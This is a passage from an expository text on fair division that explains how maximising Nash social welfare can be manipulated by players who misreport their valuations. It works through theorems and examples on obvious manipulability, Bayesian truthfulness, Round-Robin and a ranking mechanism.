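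|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 1.68 | 78% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 61% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 1.19 | 47% | 59% |
| 1 | 1 | 37% | 50% |

The last two columns concern each player's individual value, in groups of any size, rather than NSW.

Partial Allocation is no longer truthful when parts of a single good can differ in value. Suppose the organiser always discards land from the western end of a player's plot. A player who wants only the eastern part can claim to value the whole plot evenly, and then lose only land she doesn't want. In known examples, lying multiplies her value by up to 1.445, and it can't multiply it by more than e. If the organiser chooses the discarded strip at random, the mechanism becomes truthful in expectation.

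The chance to double her value gives a player a strong incentive to lie. The usual defence is that finding her best lie requires knowing a good deal about the others' reports and solving a difficult problem. Limiting each player's gain also does not by itself limit the damage when everyone lies. For divisible goods with additive valuations, the equilibrium bound for the Fisher market provides that second limit.

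Neither argument helps with indivisible goods. Suppose Alice values a lamp at 1 and a painting at 200, and Bob values them at 1 and 100. Maximising NSW gives Bob the lamp. If he claims that the lamp is worthless to him, he gets the painting and multiplies his value by 100. Larger values for the painting can make this factor as large as we like.

### Lies that need no inside knowledge

Bob does not need to know Alice's values to think of that lie. Peter Troyan and Thayer Morrill proposed in 2020 that designers should at least rule out lies that improve a player's worst or best case, because a player who cannot predict what the others will report may still notice such a lie.

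Maximising NSW fails this test. When two players both claim to want only the painting, the organiser must give it to one of them, say Bob. Bob can then guarantee himself the painting by claiming to want nothing else, whatever Alice reports. If he honestly reports that he values the lamp at 1 and the painting at 100, he may end up with the lamp. Breaking the tie with a coin toss doesn't help, because at least one player still gets the painting with a probability of at least one half, which is worth 50 on average to Bob.

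Psomas and Verma (2022) prove in *Fair and Efficient Allocations Without Obvious Manipulations* that every mechanism that always maximises NSW is obviously manipulable, for any number of players and even with random tie-breaking. Their example for three players has four goods.

| | Good 1 | Good 2 | Good 3 | Good 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's true values | 3.9 | 3 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Alice's false report | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
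| Bob's report | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Carol's report | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If Alice is honest, the best allocation gives her only good 3, gives Bob good 2 and gives Carol the other two, for a product of 2 × 1 × 3 = 6. Also giving Alice good 1 or good 4 would lower the product to 5.9 or 5.8. Alice's worst case when she is honest is therefore at most 2. It is exactly 2, because maximising NSW guarantees envy-freeness up to one good, and an allocation that gave Alice only good 4 or nothing would violate that.

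With the false report, Alice never ends up with only good 3 or only good 4. Suppose she got only good 4. One of the others would then have at least two of the first three goods. If that player had goods 1 and 2, Alice would envy them under her reported values, even after one good was removed from their bundle. If that player had, say, goods 2 and 3, moving good 2 to Alice would triple her reported value and moving good 3 would double it. Good 2 would then have to make up at least two thirds of the other player's value and good 3 at least half, which is impossible. The same argument rules out Alice getting only good 3, so she always gets good 1, good 2 or at least two goods, and her worst case rises from 2 to 2.9.

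These proofs rely on the convention that when NSW must be zero, the organiser gives as many players as possible something they value. If he handed out nothing in those cases, the worst case would be zero for every report, since another player could always claim that everything is worthless. Lying could not improve the best case either, because each of the other n − 1 players must get a good to keep NSW positive, and an honest player could already receive everything except her n − 1 least valued goods. Maximising NSW would therefore pass the test, although Bob could still multiply his value by 100 if he knew what Alice would report.

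Psomas and Verma also show how to convert any non-wasteful algorithm that guarantees envy-freeness up to one good into a mechanism that is not obviously manipulable. The conversion preserves that guarantee and Pareto optimality. If the original algorithm maximises NSW, the conversion changes nothing when there are at least three players and all reported values are positive.

The converted mechanism can do badly when some values are zero. Suppose Alice wants goods a and c, Bob wants b and d, and Carol wants a and b. The mechanism gives Alice and Bob everything they want and Carol nothing, so NSW is zero, although giving a to Carol would make NSW positive. The allocation is still envy-free up to one good, because Carol wants only one good in each of the other bundles.

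Whether a mechanism passes the test therefore depends heavily on what it does in rare cases, and passing offers little protection against informed players. The test is most useful as a warning, because a mechanism that fails it encourages even people who know nothing about the other players to lie.

### Honesty that pays on average

Bayesian truthfulness gives weight to every possibility, not only the extremes. It averages over the values the other players may have, whereas truthfulness in expectation averages over the mechanism's own lottery.

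Gkatzelis, Psomas and colleagues (2023), in *Getting More by Knowing Less*, prove that maximising NSW without payments fails this test too, even when each player's values add up to 1 and all such valuations are equally likely. A case with two goods shows why. Suppose Alice values the first good at u and the second at 1 − u, and Bob values them at w and 1 − w. Maximising NSW gives Alice the first good if u is greater than w. If she reports r instead of u, and w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, she gets the first good with probability r. Her expected value is

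r × u + (1 − r) × (1 − u).

If her true value u for the first good is above 1/2, her average payoff rises with her reported value r, so she does best by claiming that only the first good matters. With u = 0.6, she gets 0.52 on average if she reports honestly and 0.6 if she lies. The same theorem rules out maximising the sum or the minimum of the values.

Other fair procedures do become truthful on average. In Round-Robin, players take turns picking one good. Suppose Alice picks first and third, and values a desk at 10, a lamp at 9 and a rug at 1. If she knew that Bob wanted the lamp most and the desk least, she would take the lamp first and the desk later. But if Bob is equally likely to have any ranking, taking the desk first gives her 10 + (9 + 1)/2 = 15 on average, compared with 9 + (10 + 1)/2 = 14.5 if she takes the lamp first.

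Gkatzelis and colleagues prove that a version of Round-Robin in which players may pass is Bayesian truthful whenever each player is equally likely to rank the goods in any order. The mechanism is also envy-free up to one good, but its NSW can still be low. In the example behind the deterministic impossibility, Alice would pick b first, and with Bob's original values NSW would be a tenth of its maximum.

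*Truthful Fair Division under Stochastic Valuations* gets closer to the maximum by assuming that there are many goods and that every player's value for each good is drawn independently from the same distribution. Its ranking mechanism gives each good to the player who ranks it highest, and breaks ties by a fixed order. With two players and four goods, the player who wins ties has a 100, 75, 50 and 25 per cent chance of getting her first, second, third and fourth choices respectively. These chances are the same whichever good she puts in each place, so she does best by ranking the goods honestly. The organiser does not need to know the distribution.

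The paper proves that as the number of goods grows, the mechanism's expected sum of values approaches the maximum, and the probability that the allocation is envy-free approaches 1. For a fixed number of players, n, a short argument extends the efficiency result to NSW. A geometric mean cannot exceed an average, so NSW is at most 1/n of the highest possible sum. With many goods, symmetry brings each player's value close to that limit, so NSW approaches its maximum too. The NSW result holds even if each player states her values in her own unit, because units affect neither the rankings nor the approximation ratio.

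In this random model, requiring dominant-strategy honesty still lowers the sum of values that a mechanism can guarantee. With two players and no payments, no mechanism that meets this requirement can guarantee more than 85.4 per cent of the expected maximum sum for every distribution. For larger groups, the best known guarantee is 74.5 per cent.

Requiring only Bayesian truthfulness does not make a worst-case guarantee for NSW possible if the distribution may be arbitrary, because the impossibility proof for deterministic mechanisms with fixed payments holds even if everyone knows Alice's values.

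The main objection is that these mechanisms depend on what players believe about one another. The ranking mechanism partly answers this, because players don't have to estimate a distribution, but they must still have no idea which goods are popular. Suppose Alice values a painting at 10, a lamp at 9 and a rug at 1, and everyone knows that Bob, who wins ties, will rank the painting first. He is equally likely to rank the other two in either order. If Alice ranks the goods honestly, she loses the painting and gets the lamp only half the time, for an average value of 4.5. If she ranks the lamp first, she is certain to get it, which doubles her average to 9.
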